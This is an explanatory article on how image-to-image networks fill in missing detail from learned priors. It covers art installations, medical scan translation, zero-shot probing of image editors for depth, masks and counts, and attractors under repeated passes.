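The input therefore places 100 conditions on 172,800 unknowns. Ignoring the limits on pixel brightness, there are 172,700 independent ways to change the picture without changing the input. For instance, if a visitor replaced a mid-grey cloth with one in fine black and white checks of the same average brightness, the network would receive the same input and produce the same output, apart from any random noise.

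The fine detail in the output can't come from the camera, because the blur has removed it, and noise isn't a plausible source of convincing petals or foam. That leaves what the network learned in training. This alone doesn't separate the effect of the training images from that of the architecture or the objective. Comparing networks largely does, because networks with the same architecture and training method produce petals when trained on one set of pictures and foam when trained on another.

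The figure of 172,700 overstates how much the network has to supply, because neighbouring pixels are similar. The camera still determines the layout. At the installation's full output size of 512 by 512 pixels, the blurred input keeps about 21 by 21 grey values, enough to show where a hand or a cable is.

A user can separate the layout from the detail by applying the same grey conversion and 24-fold shrinking to each network's output. If the waves and flowers networks both followed the input, the two shrunken pictures should nearly match. The remaining differences between the full outputs are then in what the input didn't specify, and they reflect the networks' priors.

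An ordinary pix2pix network has less to supply than the one in *Learning to See*. In edges2cats, the network has to add colour and fur but can copy the drawn contours through its skip connections. The network in *Learning to See* also has skip connections, but they can copy only a blur, so it has to supply the contours too. When Akten turned off the shrinking and smoothed the camera picture with another filter that keeps edges sharp, unwanted fine artefacts appeared in the outputs. Shrinking the picture slightly removed them.

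The disadvantage is that the user can no longer test small marks. A black dot 6 pixels wide and 6 high on white paper covers one sixteenth of a block. It lowers the block's average by only 16 levels out of 255, and the network receives no information about its shape. To test whether a dot becomes an eye, the user needs a sharper input. Akten trained hundreds of networks with factors from 2 to 64 and chose 24 for the look of the results. At a factor of 2, the network has to produce 12 colour values from each grey value, and at 64 it has to produce 12,288.

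### Does foam around rocks show knowledge of structure?

In one frame from the waves network, white foam surrounds dark shapes that look like rocks. Akten and colleagues tentatively suggest that the network "contains knowledge of the structure of elements" in its training pictures. It might have learned that waves break against rocks, or only that light areas are foam and dark areas are rock or deep water. In the second case, a dark object on a lighter table would be enough to produce the same scene.

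Akten's later tests give some support to the simpler explanation. The output lost foam when the input was darker, and swapping light and dark in the input turned foam into water and water into foam, so brightness strongly affects where foam appears. The tests don't rule out the other explanation, because foam is bright and a network that had learned about rocks and surf would also respond to brightness.

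A better test would place two equally light patches on the table, one touching a dark object and the other alone. If the first became foam and the second became pale water or glare, the network would be using the surroundings as well as the brightness. If both became foam, that would not be evidence that the network had learned anything about rocks. A dark object with no light area around it would be a less useful test, since a real photograph of a rock in surf would still have a light rim after blurring, and the network would therefore be correct to produce no foam.

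The flowers network offers a stronger example. In exhibition photographs, it turned a white headphone earpiece on a cloth into the light centre of a flower, with the cloth as its petals. Black earpieces became dark centres, so brightness alone can't explain the result. Akten hadn't planned this effect, but noticed that flowers formed when an earpiece lay in the middle of a large area of cloth. The network seems to have learned something about how a flower is arranged, although a few chosen photographs can't show how reliably it reproduces that arrangement. Sliding an earpiece towards the edge of the cloth would show how much the arrangement matters.

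### A network trained on *Blade Runner*

In *Autoencoding Video Frames* (2016), Terence Broad trained an autoencoder on a single film, going six times through 157,224 frames of *Blade Runner*. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from the list. The trained network could process frames from any other film. When it processed *Man with a Movie Camera*, a black-and-white documentary from 1929, the output was in colour and resembled *Blade Runner* (Broad and Grierson, *Autoencoding Blade Runner*, 2017). A black-and-white frame contains no colours to copy, so the colours in the output must have come from what the network had learned. The network preserved much less of the content, and individual frames from other films were difficult to recognise.

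Broad also trained a network with the same architecture on *A Scanner Darkly* and ran each film through the other film's network. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the second film supplied 137,871 frames and Broad reduced the noise added during training on a different schedule.

Neither network could reproduce a completely black frame. The *Blade Runner* network returned a greenish haze, which Broad and Grierson attribute to the small number of black frames in its training set. They may be right, but the two networks share an architecture and a training method, which could also explain why both failed. Retraining one of them with more black frames would test Broad and Grierson's explanation.

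### Changing the share of tumours in the training set

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to translate one type of MRI brain scan, FLAIR, into another, T1-weighted. They varied only one property of the training images, the share that showed a tumour. The data set contained both types of scan for every slice of the brain, so they could compare each output with the real T1-weighted scan.

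They started with 1,700 slices, half of them with tumours. They used 1,400 to build training sets and kept 300 for testing, of which 53% had tumours. They trained 33 networks, one for each combination of three methods and 11 shares of tumour images, from 0% to 100%. To count tumours in the outputs, they used a classifier that was right on 80% of the test set.

The first method was CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired images. Its discriminator checks only whether an output looks like the T1 examples, and a second network has to recover the original scan from the output. Cohen and colleagues kept the FLAIR examples half healthy and half with tumours, and changed only the T1 examples. The classifier labelled a larger share of outputs as having tumours as the share of T1 examples with tumours rose. The network removed tumours when all the T1 examples in its training data were healthy, and added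 them when all the T1 examples had tumours.

This follows from the training objective. If every T1 example is healthy, the discriminator can treat any tumour as a sign of a fake, so the translating network does better by removing it. To match a training set containing only tumour scans, the network would have to add a tumour to each of the about 141 healthy test slices. Requiring a second network to recover the original scan doesn't necessarily prevent these changes, because, as Cohen and colleagues note, the first network can encode the missing information in its output.

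The second method resembled pix2pix and used paired scans. The classifier's labels were more stable, but the pixel error still changed with the share of tumours. The third method used only the pixel difference, and its results changed the least. Its main failure was that it couldn't translate tumours properly when the training set contained none. When every training slice contained tumours, it still translated healthy slices. Cohen and colleagues think this is because each training slice also contained healthy tissue.

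The percentages are rough because the classifier is wrong on a fifth of the test set, and it may do worse on translated scans. But the pictures support the trend: in some slices that the classifier labelled as having a tumour for all 33 networks, the tumour faded when the share of tumours in training was low and grew when it was high. The methods are harder to compare, because the share of tumours changed in both the inputs and the targets for the two paired methods, but only in the targets for CycleGAN. Still, the pixel-difference networks and the pix2pix-like ones had the same training sets and responded differently, so a biased output need not come from biased data alone.

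Cohen and colleagues call their most extreme examples a caricature, but researchers have since found similar errors under more ordinary conditions. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to whoever uses the image. They explain that when a scanner records less, a network may fill in what is missing using priors "not specific to the person being scanned", which is close to the explanation given by the count for the blurred table. They say that such errors must be expected when a disease was absent from the training data. In one of their examples, a network enlarged a CT scan that had been reduced four-fold, and added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features. The additions became evident only when the result was compared with the full scan.

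Networks that reconstruct images from raw MRI measurements can make similar errors. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces two examples from earlier research. One reconstruction has an extra fold in the brain, and the other doesn't show the tear in the patient's meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee.

These examples don't show how often such errors mislead doctors. *Clinical Utility of AI-Enabled CT-to-MRI Translation for Degenerative Spinal Disorders* compared diagnoses that readers made from CT scans alone with those they made after also seeing a translated MRI image. After seeing the added image, readers changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 110 cases and a right one to a wrong one in 16, counting each reader separately. Some of the 16 may be ordinary changes of mind. The study also checked diagnoses rather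 than images, so it would have missed a false structure that didn't affect the diagnosis.

*Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images in glioma segmentation* compared synthetic brain scans with real ones. The synthetic scans scored highly for similarity and their tumours were about the right size, but there were subtle changes inside the tumours. A similarity score averaged over a whole scan can easily miss such changes, since a tumour may occupy only a small part of the scan.

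There is no standard test for such errors yet. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* calls for one. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, a review of 160 studies of synthetic diagnostic images, found that evaluation methods varied widely and that most studies still used generative adversarial networks, the family that includes CycleGAN and pix2pix. Repeating Cohen and colleagues' experiment on a new system would show whether its outputs change with the share of diseased images in the training set. This would require training the system many times and would cover only the diseases that the experimenter thought to vary.

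## Asking an image editor to draw depth, objects and counts

An image editor accepts instructions, so a user can test directly what it has learned by asking for drawings that have a measurable right answer. The user can give it a photograph of a table and ask for a grey picture in which near things are bright and far things are dark, a white silhouette of a cup on a black background, or a red dot on every cup. It is harder to judge from a picture of the sea whether a network has learned that foam gathers around rocks, because nobody knows exactly what the right picture would be.

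The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a photograph x and write an instruction p that states the task and the format of the answer.
2. Run the editor, which returns the drawing G(x, p).
3. Apply an extractor E, a fixed computation that turns the drawing into a measurement z.
4. Compare z with the true distances, outline or count.

In symbols,

$$z = E(G(x,p))$$

The extractor has to be the same for every model, or a difference in z could come from the extractor. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, built a benchmark called ProbeGen on this procedure. It compares 20 models on 500 pictures from each of 11 existing data sets. The models include image editors, specialist networks built for one task, and language models that take a picture as input and answer in text. The editors were tested zero-shot, which means they received no extra training for the test.

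### Masks and dots

For a mask, the editor should paint the object white and everything else black. Real outputs contain greys, so the extractor converts the drawing to grey values and assigns every pixel brighter than a threshold to the object. A fixed threshold can fail badly. If the editor paints the cup at 180 and the background at 60, a threshold of 225 finds no cup at all. Di and colleagues used Otsu's method, which chooses the threshold for each picture separately. It tries the possible thresholds and keeps the one that maximises

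$$w_0\,w_1\,(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2$$

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the average grey values of those two groups. For the cup, the threshold falls somewhere between 60 and 180.

A mask's score is its intersection over union with the correct outline, which is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or about 67 out of 100. In a trial with Google's editor Nano Banana 2, four ways of choosing the threshold gave average scores between 67.3 and 68.8, so the choice made little difference for that editor.

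The extractor matters much more for counting. It keeps only strongly red pixels, uses the difference image to discard those that were already red in the photograph, and then counts the remaining patches of about the right size and roundness. On 100 trial pictures, counting all connected red patches gave an average error of 38 objects per picture. Discarding the pixels that were already red and filtering patches by size and roundness reduced the error on the same drawings to 5.1.

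The comparison with the photograph helps most when the editor leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. GPT-Image-2 redraws the whole picture, so many of its red pixels count as new. Without the check on shape, its average error was 10.9, compared with 5.5 for Nano Banana 2. Even with the full extractor, touching dots merge into one, and an aisle of red packaging can hide real dots or produce false ones.

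### Fitting a depth map of four pixels

A grey depth map has no units. The editor may paint the nearest object at 240 or at 200, and nothing in the instruction fixes how many metres a grey level represents. The extractor therefore fits a scale s and a shift t to each picture, by choosing the values that minimise

$$\sum_i (s\,g_i + t - d_i)^2$$

where gᵢ is the grey value of pixel i and dᵢ is its true distance.

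Suppose a picture has four pixels at true distances of 1, 2, 3 and 6 metres, and the editor paints them 240, 120, 80 and 40. The average grey value is 120 and the average distance is 3 metres. To find s, multiply each pixel's deviation from the average grey value by its deviation from the average distance, and add up the products:

$$(120)(-2) + (0)(-1) + (-40)(0) + (-80)(3) = -480$$

Dividing by 22,400, the sum of the squared grey deviations, gives s = −0.0214. The scale s is negative because brighter pixels are nearer. The shift is t = 3 + 0.0214 × 120 = 5.57.

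| True distance | Grey value | Fitted to distance | Fitted to 1/distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 240 | 0.43 m | 1 m |
| 2 m | 120 | 3.00 m | 2 m |
| 3 m | 80 | 3.86 m | 3 m |
| 6 m | 40 | 4.71 m | 6 m |

Researchers usually report two scores. One is the relative error, the average of each error divided by the true distance, which is 39% in the third column. The other, δ₁, is the share of pixels whose fitted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, which is zero here. Yet the editor ordered the pixels correctly by distance, and each grey value is exactly 240 divided by the distance. If the extractor fits 1/distance instead, it finds s = 1/240 and t = 0, every fitted distance is exact, and δ₁ rises to one for the same drawing.

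Real results depend on this choice too. In *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored two open editors both ways. On NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs, Qwen-Image-Edit had a δ₁ of 0.927 and LongCat-Image-Edit 0.840 when the fit used 1/distance. When the fit used distance, the order reversed, with Qwen at 0.792 and LongCat at 0.832. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, switching from 1/distance to distance lowered Qwen's δ₁ from 0.901 to 0.413. A comparison that uses the same extractor for every model can therefore still be unfair, because the extractor may suit one editor's grey scale better than another's.

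The fit can also hide errors. The formula allows s to take either sign, so an editor that painted far things bright, against the instruction, could still get a perfect score. A useful control would be to run a greyscale copy of the original photograph through the same extractor. Any accuracy the copy achieved would come from the fit and from ordinary light and shade in the scene.

### Veo 3 and Vision Banana

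ProbeGen builds on two earlier studies from Google. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the video generator Veo 3 by supplying a photograph as the first frame and describing how the scene should change. Veo 3 scored 0.77 on 50 photographs when asked to turn all edges into black outlines, while a specialist network scored 0.90. Some of Veo 3's outlines lost points for including leaves and tyre treads that the human annotators hadn't traced. On 50 easy photographs with one to three large objects, its masks scored 0.74.

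Both scores are for the best of ten attempts, and for masks also the best frame, so a user who had to choose without knowing the answer would usually do worse. The mask score fell to 0.66 when the instruction asked for a white background instead of a green one, and Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that green screens in the training videos may explain this. The service also uses a language model to rewrite each instruction, so G here is the language model and the video generator together. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles among their tasks.

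Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, gave the editor Nano Banana Pro some extra training so that it would draw maps in an exact format. They mixed a small amount of data from vision tasks into its usual training data and called the result Vision Banana. For depth, it learned a colour code that an extractor can convert back to metres without fitting a scale or a shift. With their settings, an object at d metres gets the value

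$$f(d) = 1 - \frac{1}{(1+d/10)^2}$$

which sets how far along a path of colours from black to white its colour lies. At 1 metre the colour is 17% of the way along and at 10 metres 75%, so the code gives nearby distances more room. On four data sets, the average δ₁ was 0.929, against 0.918 for the specialist Depth Anything 3. Vision Banana also beat the segmentation model SAM 3 on street scenes, by 69.9 to 65.2.

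People judged Vision Banana's ordinary pictures and edits about as good as Nano Banana Pro's. Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro could already interpret scenes and that the extra training only unlocked the ability. These results alone don't show that, because the extra training used distances from computer-generated scenes and masks from other models, and may have taught the task as well as the format. ProbeGen tests Nano Banana Pro directly. On a set of phrases that each describe one object in a photograph, Nano Banana Pro scored 67.1 for its masks, while Vision Banana had scored 73.8. The comparison is rough because the prompts and pictures differed, but most of the ability to draw masks seems to have been present before the extra training. The evidence is weaker for depth. Nano Banana Pro's relative error on NYUv2 was 12.3% even with a fitted scale and shift, while Vision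 Banana's was 8.1% without them.

### Results from ProbeGen

ProbeGen's hardest masks come from questions that require some reasoning. For example, the editor should mark the cow when asked for "the source of the dairy we eat". The table gives the average scores of three editors and three specialist systems. Two of the specialist systems use a language model to work out what to look for and SAM 3 to outline it.

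| Model | Reasoning questions | Paintings | Manga | Ordinary photographs (RefCOCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 70.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 70.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 41.6 | 64.1 | 28.4 | 56.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 25.2 | 49.4 | 13.0 | 30.9 |
| SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.7 | 63.5 | 13.7 | 70.7 |
| SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.5 | 63.0 | 18.0 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-SAMTok | 34.3 | 75.5 | 14.5 | 79.4 |

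Nano Banana 2 leads by 8 points on the reasoning questions, which is unlikely to be chance because an average of 500 scores between 0 and 100 has a standard error of at most 2.2 points. Nano Banana 2 also leads the best specialist by 37 points on manga and by 7 on paintings. The specialists lead on RefCOCO, a standard set of photographs, though SAMTok's training data included it.

Only some image editors do well. Nano Banana Pro scored about the same as Nano Banana 2, but Qwen-Image-Edit did worse than every specialist in all four columns of the table, and came close to the weakest specialist only on manga. A good score from one editor still shows that such a system can draw accurate masks, even if another editor scores poorly.

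For depth, the order of the editors is reversed. Qwen-Image-Edit had a relative error of 5.6% on NYUv2 and 8.9% on KITTI, close to the 4.5% and 10.3% of the specialist Depth Anything V2. Nano Banana 2's errors were 12.8% and 18.3%. Di and colleagues don't specify whether they fitted distance or 1/distance. Qwen's KITTI error is close to the 9.3% that Yang and colleagues measured with 1/distance and far from their 32.9% with distance, so Di and colleagues more likely fitted 1/distance. On one graphics card, Depth Anything V2 processes 828 photographs a minute and Qwen-Image-Edit processes 1.5.

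For counting, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answers with a number in text, had the smallest average error, 4.4 objects per picture. The average error was 7.3 for Nano Banana 2, which marks objects with dots, and 16.7 for the specialist, CountGD++. But Nano Banana 2 made fewer very large errors than Gemini. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight by squaring each error before averaging, was 15.5, compared with 23.7 for Gemini. The dots also show which objects the editor marked, so a user can find its mistakes, which isn't possible from a number alone. Four of the editors produced no usable dots.

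### Good depth maps and bad surface normals

Before ProbeGen, Liu and colleagues had tested three open editors on 654 photographs from NYUv2. They asked for depth maps and also for surface normals. A normal is an arrow that points straight out of a surface, and a normal map shows its direction as a colour:

$$(R, G, B) = \frac{(n_x, n_y, n_z) + 1}{2}$$

Here n is a vector of length one with sideways, upward and outward components, and G is the green value. A wall facing the camera has n = (0, 0, 1) and gets the colour (0.5, 0.5, 1), a light blue. The extractor reverses the formula to recover the drawn direction, then measures the angle between it and the true direction.

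| Editor | Depth, δ₁ | Surface normals, average error |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 0.822 | 67.86° |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.756 | 20.51° |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 0.597 | 17.69° |

LongCat was the best at depth and by far the worst at surface normals, while FireRed was the reverse. FireRed's error on normals was lower than the 20.86° reported for Marigold, an image generator that researchers had retrained for the task.

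LongCat's error of 67.86° is worse than a simple guess might give. For a ball seen from a distance, painting everything light blue, as if it all faced the camera, would be wrong by 45° on average. Liu and colleagues tried all 48 ways of assigning and flipping the three axes on five pictures and used the best one for each editor, so mixed-up axes don't explain LongCat's result. When they looked at the drawings, they found that LongCat had often produced stylised pictures instead of normal maps. The extractor can't detect this because it converts every colour to a direction, so a red cushion in a stylised picture counts as a surface tilted at a definite angle, whatever its real shape.

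The depth maps make it less likely that LongCat lacks information about the shape of the room. Surface directions, or normals, follow from how distance changes across a picture. The distance to a floor grows steadily towards the top of the photograph, while the distance to a wall facing the camera barely changes. With a perfect depth map and the camera's field of view, one could therefore calculate the normals.

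LongCat's depth maps aren't perfect, though, and small depth errors matter more for normals. Suppose two points are one centimetre apart on a flat wall three metres away. If the map places one of them a centimetre too far back, its distance is wrong by only 0.3%, but the wall between the points appears to tilt by 45°. LongCat could therefore draw the layout of a room well and still have poor information about local surfaces. Smoothing its depth maps and calculating normals from them would test this. If the average error of those normals were well below 67.86°, the depth maps would contain information that LongCat's normal maps don't show.

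LongCat's lead in depth is less certain than the contrast between its depth and normals results. Liu and colleagues fitted distance, but in tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen scored higher when the fit used 1/distance. LongCat's δ₁ was above 0.82 with either fit, so its depth maps were still usable.

### Lacking knowledge or failing to follow the format

When the extractor returns a bad score, the score alone doesn't identify the cause. The editor may have misread the scene, painted the right object in the wrong colour, or redrawn the scene so that nothing lines up with the photograph.

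Changing the wording of the instruction can help separate these causes. Di and colleagues compared a short instruction, which only asked the editor to segment the named object, with one that also asked for pure white on pure black. On 100 photographs, Qwen-Image-Edit's score rose from 11.6 to 36.3, GPT-Image-2's from 24.6 to 52.5 and Seedream 5.0's from 8.0 to 40.1. The added words describe only the format and don't help the editor find the object, so much of the failure with the short instruction was a failure of format. Nano Banana 2 scored about 77 with both instructions. A third version, which also asked for sharp boundaries, raised GPT-Image-2's score by 5 points and slightly lowered the others.

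Surface normals are a similar case, in which two studies asked for the maps differently and got different results. Liu and colleagues described the colours in words, such as light green for surfaces facing up, and then corrected the axes. Qwen-Image-Edit had an average error of only 20.51° in their test. Di and colleagues later asked for the three components of the normal in the three colour channels. They found that no editor they tested, including Qwen-Image-Edit, could draw normals reliably, and described the maps as plausible at a glance but entirely inaccurate. Anyone who saw only this later result might have concluded that Qwen-Image-Edit had no information about surface direction.

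Some failures are visible in the drawing itself. In some street scenes, Liu and colleagues found that an editor had outlined an object correctly but used the wrong colour for it, which the extractor counts as an error. GPT-Image-1 and 1.5 used the right format but changed the scene, including the designs on a set of bottle caps in one example. Fitting a scale and shift to the depth map can compensate for some of this misalignment, but a misplaced mask can't be corrected afterwards. The same fault can build up as drift when a user feeds outputs back in. The Seedream editors often returned a stylised or nearly unchanged copy of the photograph. Seedream 4.5 drew depth maps but no usable masks, and Seedream 5.0 drew masks but no usable depth maps.

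Researchers can also reverse the task by giving the editor a map to turn into a photograph. Yang and colleagues supplied captions and coloured maps of where each kind of object should go, then used a separate network to label the generated photographs. Qwen, FireRed and LongCat all scored around 46 for how well these labels matched the maps. When the editors had to draw maps with ten categories from photographs in the same collection, Qwen scored 40 and LongCat 19. LongCat could evidently follow such a map much better than it could draw one, though the captions may have helped because they named things in the scene.

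Yang and colleagues also measured how much a caption contributes. They gave Qwen a caption with or without a drawing of the edges, then traced the edges in the resulting photograph. The match with the original edges was 14.9 out of 100 with the drawing and 6.8 without it. Without the drawing, adding a written description of the edges to the caption raised the score only to 7.8. The same comparison for a sketched cat would show how much the lines add to the word "cat".

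Wiedemer and colleagues argue that a model's score with one instruction is only a lower bound on what it can do. This is a fair way to read a single failure, but without further evidence, researchers could use it to excuse every failure. Claiming that the editor has the information requires positive evidence, such as a better score when only the format changes. Di and colleagues suggest testing several formats for the same task, for example counting with boxes as well as dots, or asking the editor to write its answer on the picture.

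Yang and colleagues asked image editors to mask objects that might or might not be in a photograph, and to return a plain white picture if the object was absent. The editors tended to paint a mask even when the object was absent. On a scale where 1 means perfect detection of presence and 0 means no better than chance, they scored between 0.01 and 0.09. The editors may be unable to detect that an object is missing, or they may detect it and still draw something because nearly every instruction in their training required a change. Either way, a mask of a cup isn't good evidence that the photograph contains a cup. Vision Banana avoids the problem by having a language model first decide whether the object is present. Anyone using masks as a probe should include some photographs without the object.

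### Had the editors seen such maps in training?

An editor that draws a good depth map may have learned to do so from examples, as a specialist network does, rather than by coming to understand scenes. According to Di and colleagues, the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) states that Qwen's editor was trained on depth estimation, so they treat its depth scores as close to those of a network trained for the task. They also note that the training data of the commercial editors are secret, so those editors may have had similar training.

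FireRed is a less clear case. The *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* divides its editing data into changes of content, style and structure, and doesn't list depth or normal maps among the examples. FireRed's developers used masks and people's joint positions to guide other models that made training pairs, but that isn't the same as training FireRed to draw masks. The collection also includes pictures from the internet, where depth and normal maps appear. Yang and colleagues accept that the editors they tested may have been trained on such maps, though the maps were probably a very small share of the data.

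Liu and colleagues hoped that comparing three separately trained editors would show whether the ability comes from training on image editing in general. The editors aren't independent enough to show this, because both Qwen's and LongCat's use the language model Qwen2.5-VL to process the instruction, and all three could have learned from the same maps on the internet.

Di and colleagues answer the objection with their results on manga and paintings. They argue that even if an editor was trained on many such pictures, very few would have come with masks, so its success there is harder to explain by exposure to the answers. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the editor merely reproduces masks from its training data. But an editor could have learned to draw masks for photographs and then applied the skill to manga, which it recognises from ordinary captioned pictures. That would be real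 generalisation, but it would still depend on being trained to draw masks. The reply also covers only masks, since ProbeGen has no depth test on manga or paintings.

How much the origin of an editor's skill matters depends on the purpose of the probe. A mask can show whether an editor can locate a cup, wherever the skill came from. But the origin is decisive for the claim that learning to edit pictures teaches a network about depth. A stronger test of that claim would ask for depth in a code that is unlikely to appear in any training set, such as stripes that get narrower with distance. An editor that had only learned to imitate grey depth maps should fail, though an editor could also fail because it can't draw the stripes. Training two editors on the same pictures, with the depth maps removed for one of them, would test the claim more directly, but only a developer could do that.

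## Empty inputs and repeated passes through the network

Tests with masks and depth maps use a photograph for which there is a right answer. A user can also remove the photograph, or nearly all of its content, and look for the editor's tendencies in what it adds. Feeding each output back in as the next input can reveal the same tendencies, because a bias too slight to notice in one picture may build up over many passes.

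### Inputs with little content

A blank input leaves even more open than the blurred ones in *Learning to See*. Suppose an editor has to restore a damaged photograph x to its original state y, following an instruction p. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible original:

$$P(y \mid x, p) \;\propto\; P(x \mid y, p)\; P(y \mid p)$$

The first factor on the right is the chance that damage would turn y into x. The second, P(y | p), is the prior, which is how likely y is given only the instruction. If the photograph has faded to plain white, every original would look the same by now, so the first factor is the same for every y and only the prior remains.

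Real editors don't calculate these probabilities, and probably few of their training pictures were blank. A white picture may also be a photograph of a sheet of paper, in which case the editor should return it unchanged.

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes a less extreme case, a photograph of a room so dark that its contents were barely visible. The editor brightened the picture and revealed the room, but also rewrote details, which the paper calls "prior-guided" enhancement. A user could measure this by fading a good photograph towards white in steps and asking the editor to restore each version. At 2% of full strength, the 256 grey levels shrink to six. Comparing each result with the original would show roughly how faded the photograph must be before the editor starts to invent details.

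### Restoring a photograph that nobody attached

In June 2026, users were sharing pictures that ChatGPT had made when they asked it to restore an attached photograph but didn't attach one. The prompt told ChatGPT not to ask questions or request another upload. TechNews' *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026) reported that the results were often grotesque and surreal.

In *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, Gangwar (2026) tried the prompt on both services. With no attachment, ChatGPT replied that the photograph was missing, but when Gangwar uploaded a blank white image, ChatGPT produced weird and sometimes disgusting scenes. Gemini returned the white image unchanged and invented pictures when there was no attachment. Most of these were "fairly harmless", though Gangwar considered one too disturbing to publish.

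These results show that both services can produce a detailed picture when the user supplies no visual content. They are weak evidence about what the image models produce by default, because the prompt included an apology for the photograph's content and described it as "extremely strange", which makes a strange picture a reasonable response. Even the word "restore" suggests an old or damaged photograph.

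When there was no attachment, the service may have generated a picture from the text alone, in which case the test didn't probe an image-to-image network. Gangwar's white image is a better probe, but a language model may still have interpreted the request before the image model drew anything, so the difference between ChatGPT and Gemini could come from either model. When Gangwar asked for an explanation, ChatGPT called its picture a hallucinated scene. That answer isn't independent evidence of the cause, since a language model can write a plausible explanation without any record of how the picture was made.

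People also tend to share the most disturbing pictures. If 5,000 people tried the prompt and only one picture in 50 were disturbing, there would still be about 100 disturbing pictures to share.

A better test would combine two inputs, no attachment and a white image, with two descriptions, "extremely strange" and "completely ordinary". The user would run each of the four combinations perhaps 20 times and keep every picture. If strange scenes appeared only with "extremely strange", the wording would explain them, but if they also appeared with "completely ordinary", the model's prior would be a better explanation. A fifth set of runs, asking for a new picture of something extremely strange, would show whether pretending to attach a photograph makes any difference.

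### Fixed points and attractors

Repeated passes start with a real picture and use each output as the next input:

$$x_{t+1} = G(x_t)$$

Here t counts the passes, which all use the same instruction. A fixed point is a picture x* that the network returns unchanged, so G(x*) = x*. It is an attractor if every starting picture close enough to it moves towards it over repeated passes. All the starting pictures that end there form its basin of attraction.

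A network that changes a single grey value shows how this works. Let g(x) = 0.8x + 20. The fixed point is 100, because 0.8 × 100 + 20 = 100. Subtracting 100 from both sides gives

$$g(x) - 100 = 0.8\,(x - 100), \qquad x_t = 100 + 0.8^t\,(x_0 - 100)$$

Each pass therefore removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 100.

| Pass | Starting at 200 | Starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 20 |
| 2 | 164 | 36 |
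| 3 | 151.2 | 48.8 |
| 10 | 110.7 | 89.3 |
| 20 | 101.2 | 98.8 |

The slope of 0.8 makes 100 an attractor. The function 1.2x − 20 also leaves 100 unchanged, but its slope is above 1, so a value that starts at 101 moves to 101.2, then 101.44, and keeps moving away from 100. For a picture, the Jacobian at the fixed point replaces the slope. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it multiplies certain patterns of small changes. If all of them are below 1 in absolute value, small departures shrink and the fixed point is an attractor.

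A weaker tendency is invisible in one pass. With g(x) = 0.99x + 1, a grey value of 140 becomes 139.6 after one pass and 114.6 after 100, provided the software keeps the fractions. If it saved each output in whole grey levels, 139.6 would round back to 140 and the value would never change. If an image shows no change after many passes, the file format may therefore be the reason.

*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) compares this process to *I Am Sitting in a Room*, a 1969 work by the composer Alvin Lucier. Lucier recorded a few spoken sentences, played the tape in a room while recording it again, and repeated this until the speech turned into tones that depended on the room. If the room keeps 99% of one frequency and 95% of another at each pass, the difference is hard to hear at first. After 50 passes, 61% of the first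 and 8% of the second remain.

Vats and colleagues also ran a CycleGAN for 200 round trips, turning horses into zebras and back. CycleGAN's training rewards recovering the original picture, so a single round trip should change little. Over many round trips, the pictures tended to settle into textures and stripes, though measures of their variety continued to fluctuate. The result depended on the starting picture, so one chain of passes may reveal only one of a network's attractors.

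### Autoencoders that return to their training images

In some networks, the attractors are the training pictures. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) studied networks with far more adjustable weights than they needed to fit their training data. It found that repeated passes mostly led to training examples, and that some of the networks turned arbitrary inputs into a training example in a single pass.

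Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained an autoencoder to reproduce 500 small ImageNet photographs until the training error was at most 10⁻⁸. This made every training photograph almost exactly a fixed point. A network that copied every input would also leave the photographs unchanged, but they wouldn't be attractors. To check whether the photographs were attractors in the trained network, the researchers calculated the Jacobian at each one and found that all its eigenvalues were below 1 in absolute value.

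They then damaged the photographs and passed them through the network repeatedly. Many returned to the original, and the recovery rate was well above chance even when half the picture was corrupted. Some turned into a different training photograph because the damage had moved them into another basin. In a similar network trained on 2,000 handwritten digits, one pass could leave a new digit almost unchanged in appearance, but repeated passes turned it into a training digit.

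Overparameterised autoencoders can also have attractors that aren't training pictures. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found such attractors in other networks, but found none in the network trained on 500 photographs, even when they started from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 pictures of random noise.

These results depend on training a network to reproduce its inputs, with a small training set and a very low training error. Current image editors meet none of these conditions. FireRed, for example, had a far larger training set and learned to make changes as well as preserve content. So if repeated passes through such an editor end at a particular face, that isn't good evidence that the face was in its training data.

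### Drift in image editors

Image editors also change pictures that go through them repeatedly. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026) reports noisier pixels after one edit, stray lines and a slight colour shift after two, and smudging with loss of important detail after three. It calls this a structural feature of diffusion models, but observations of one commercial system can't establish that.

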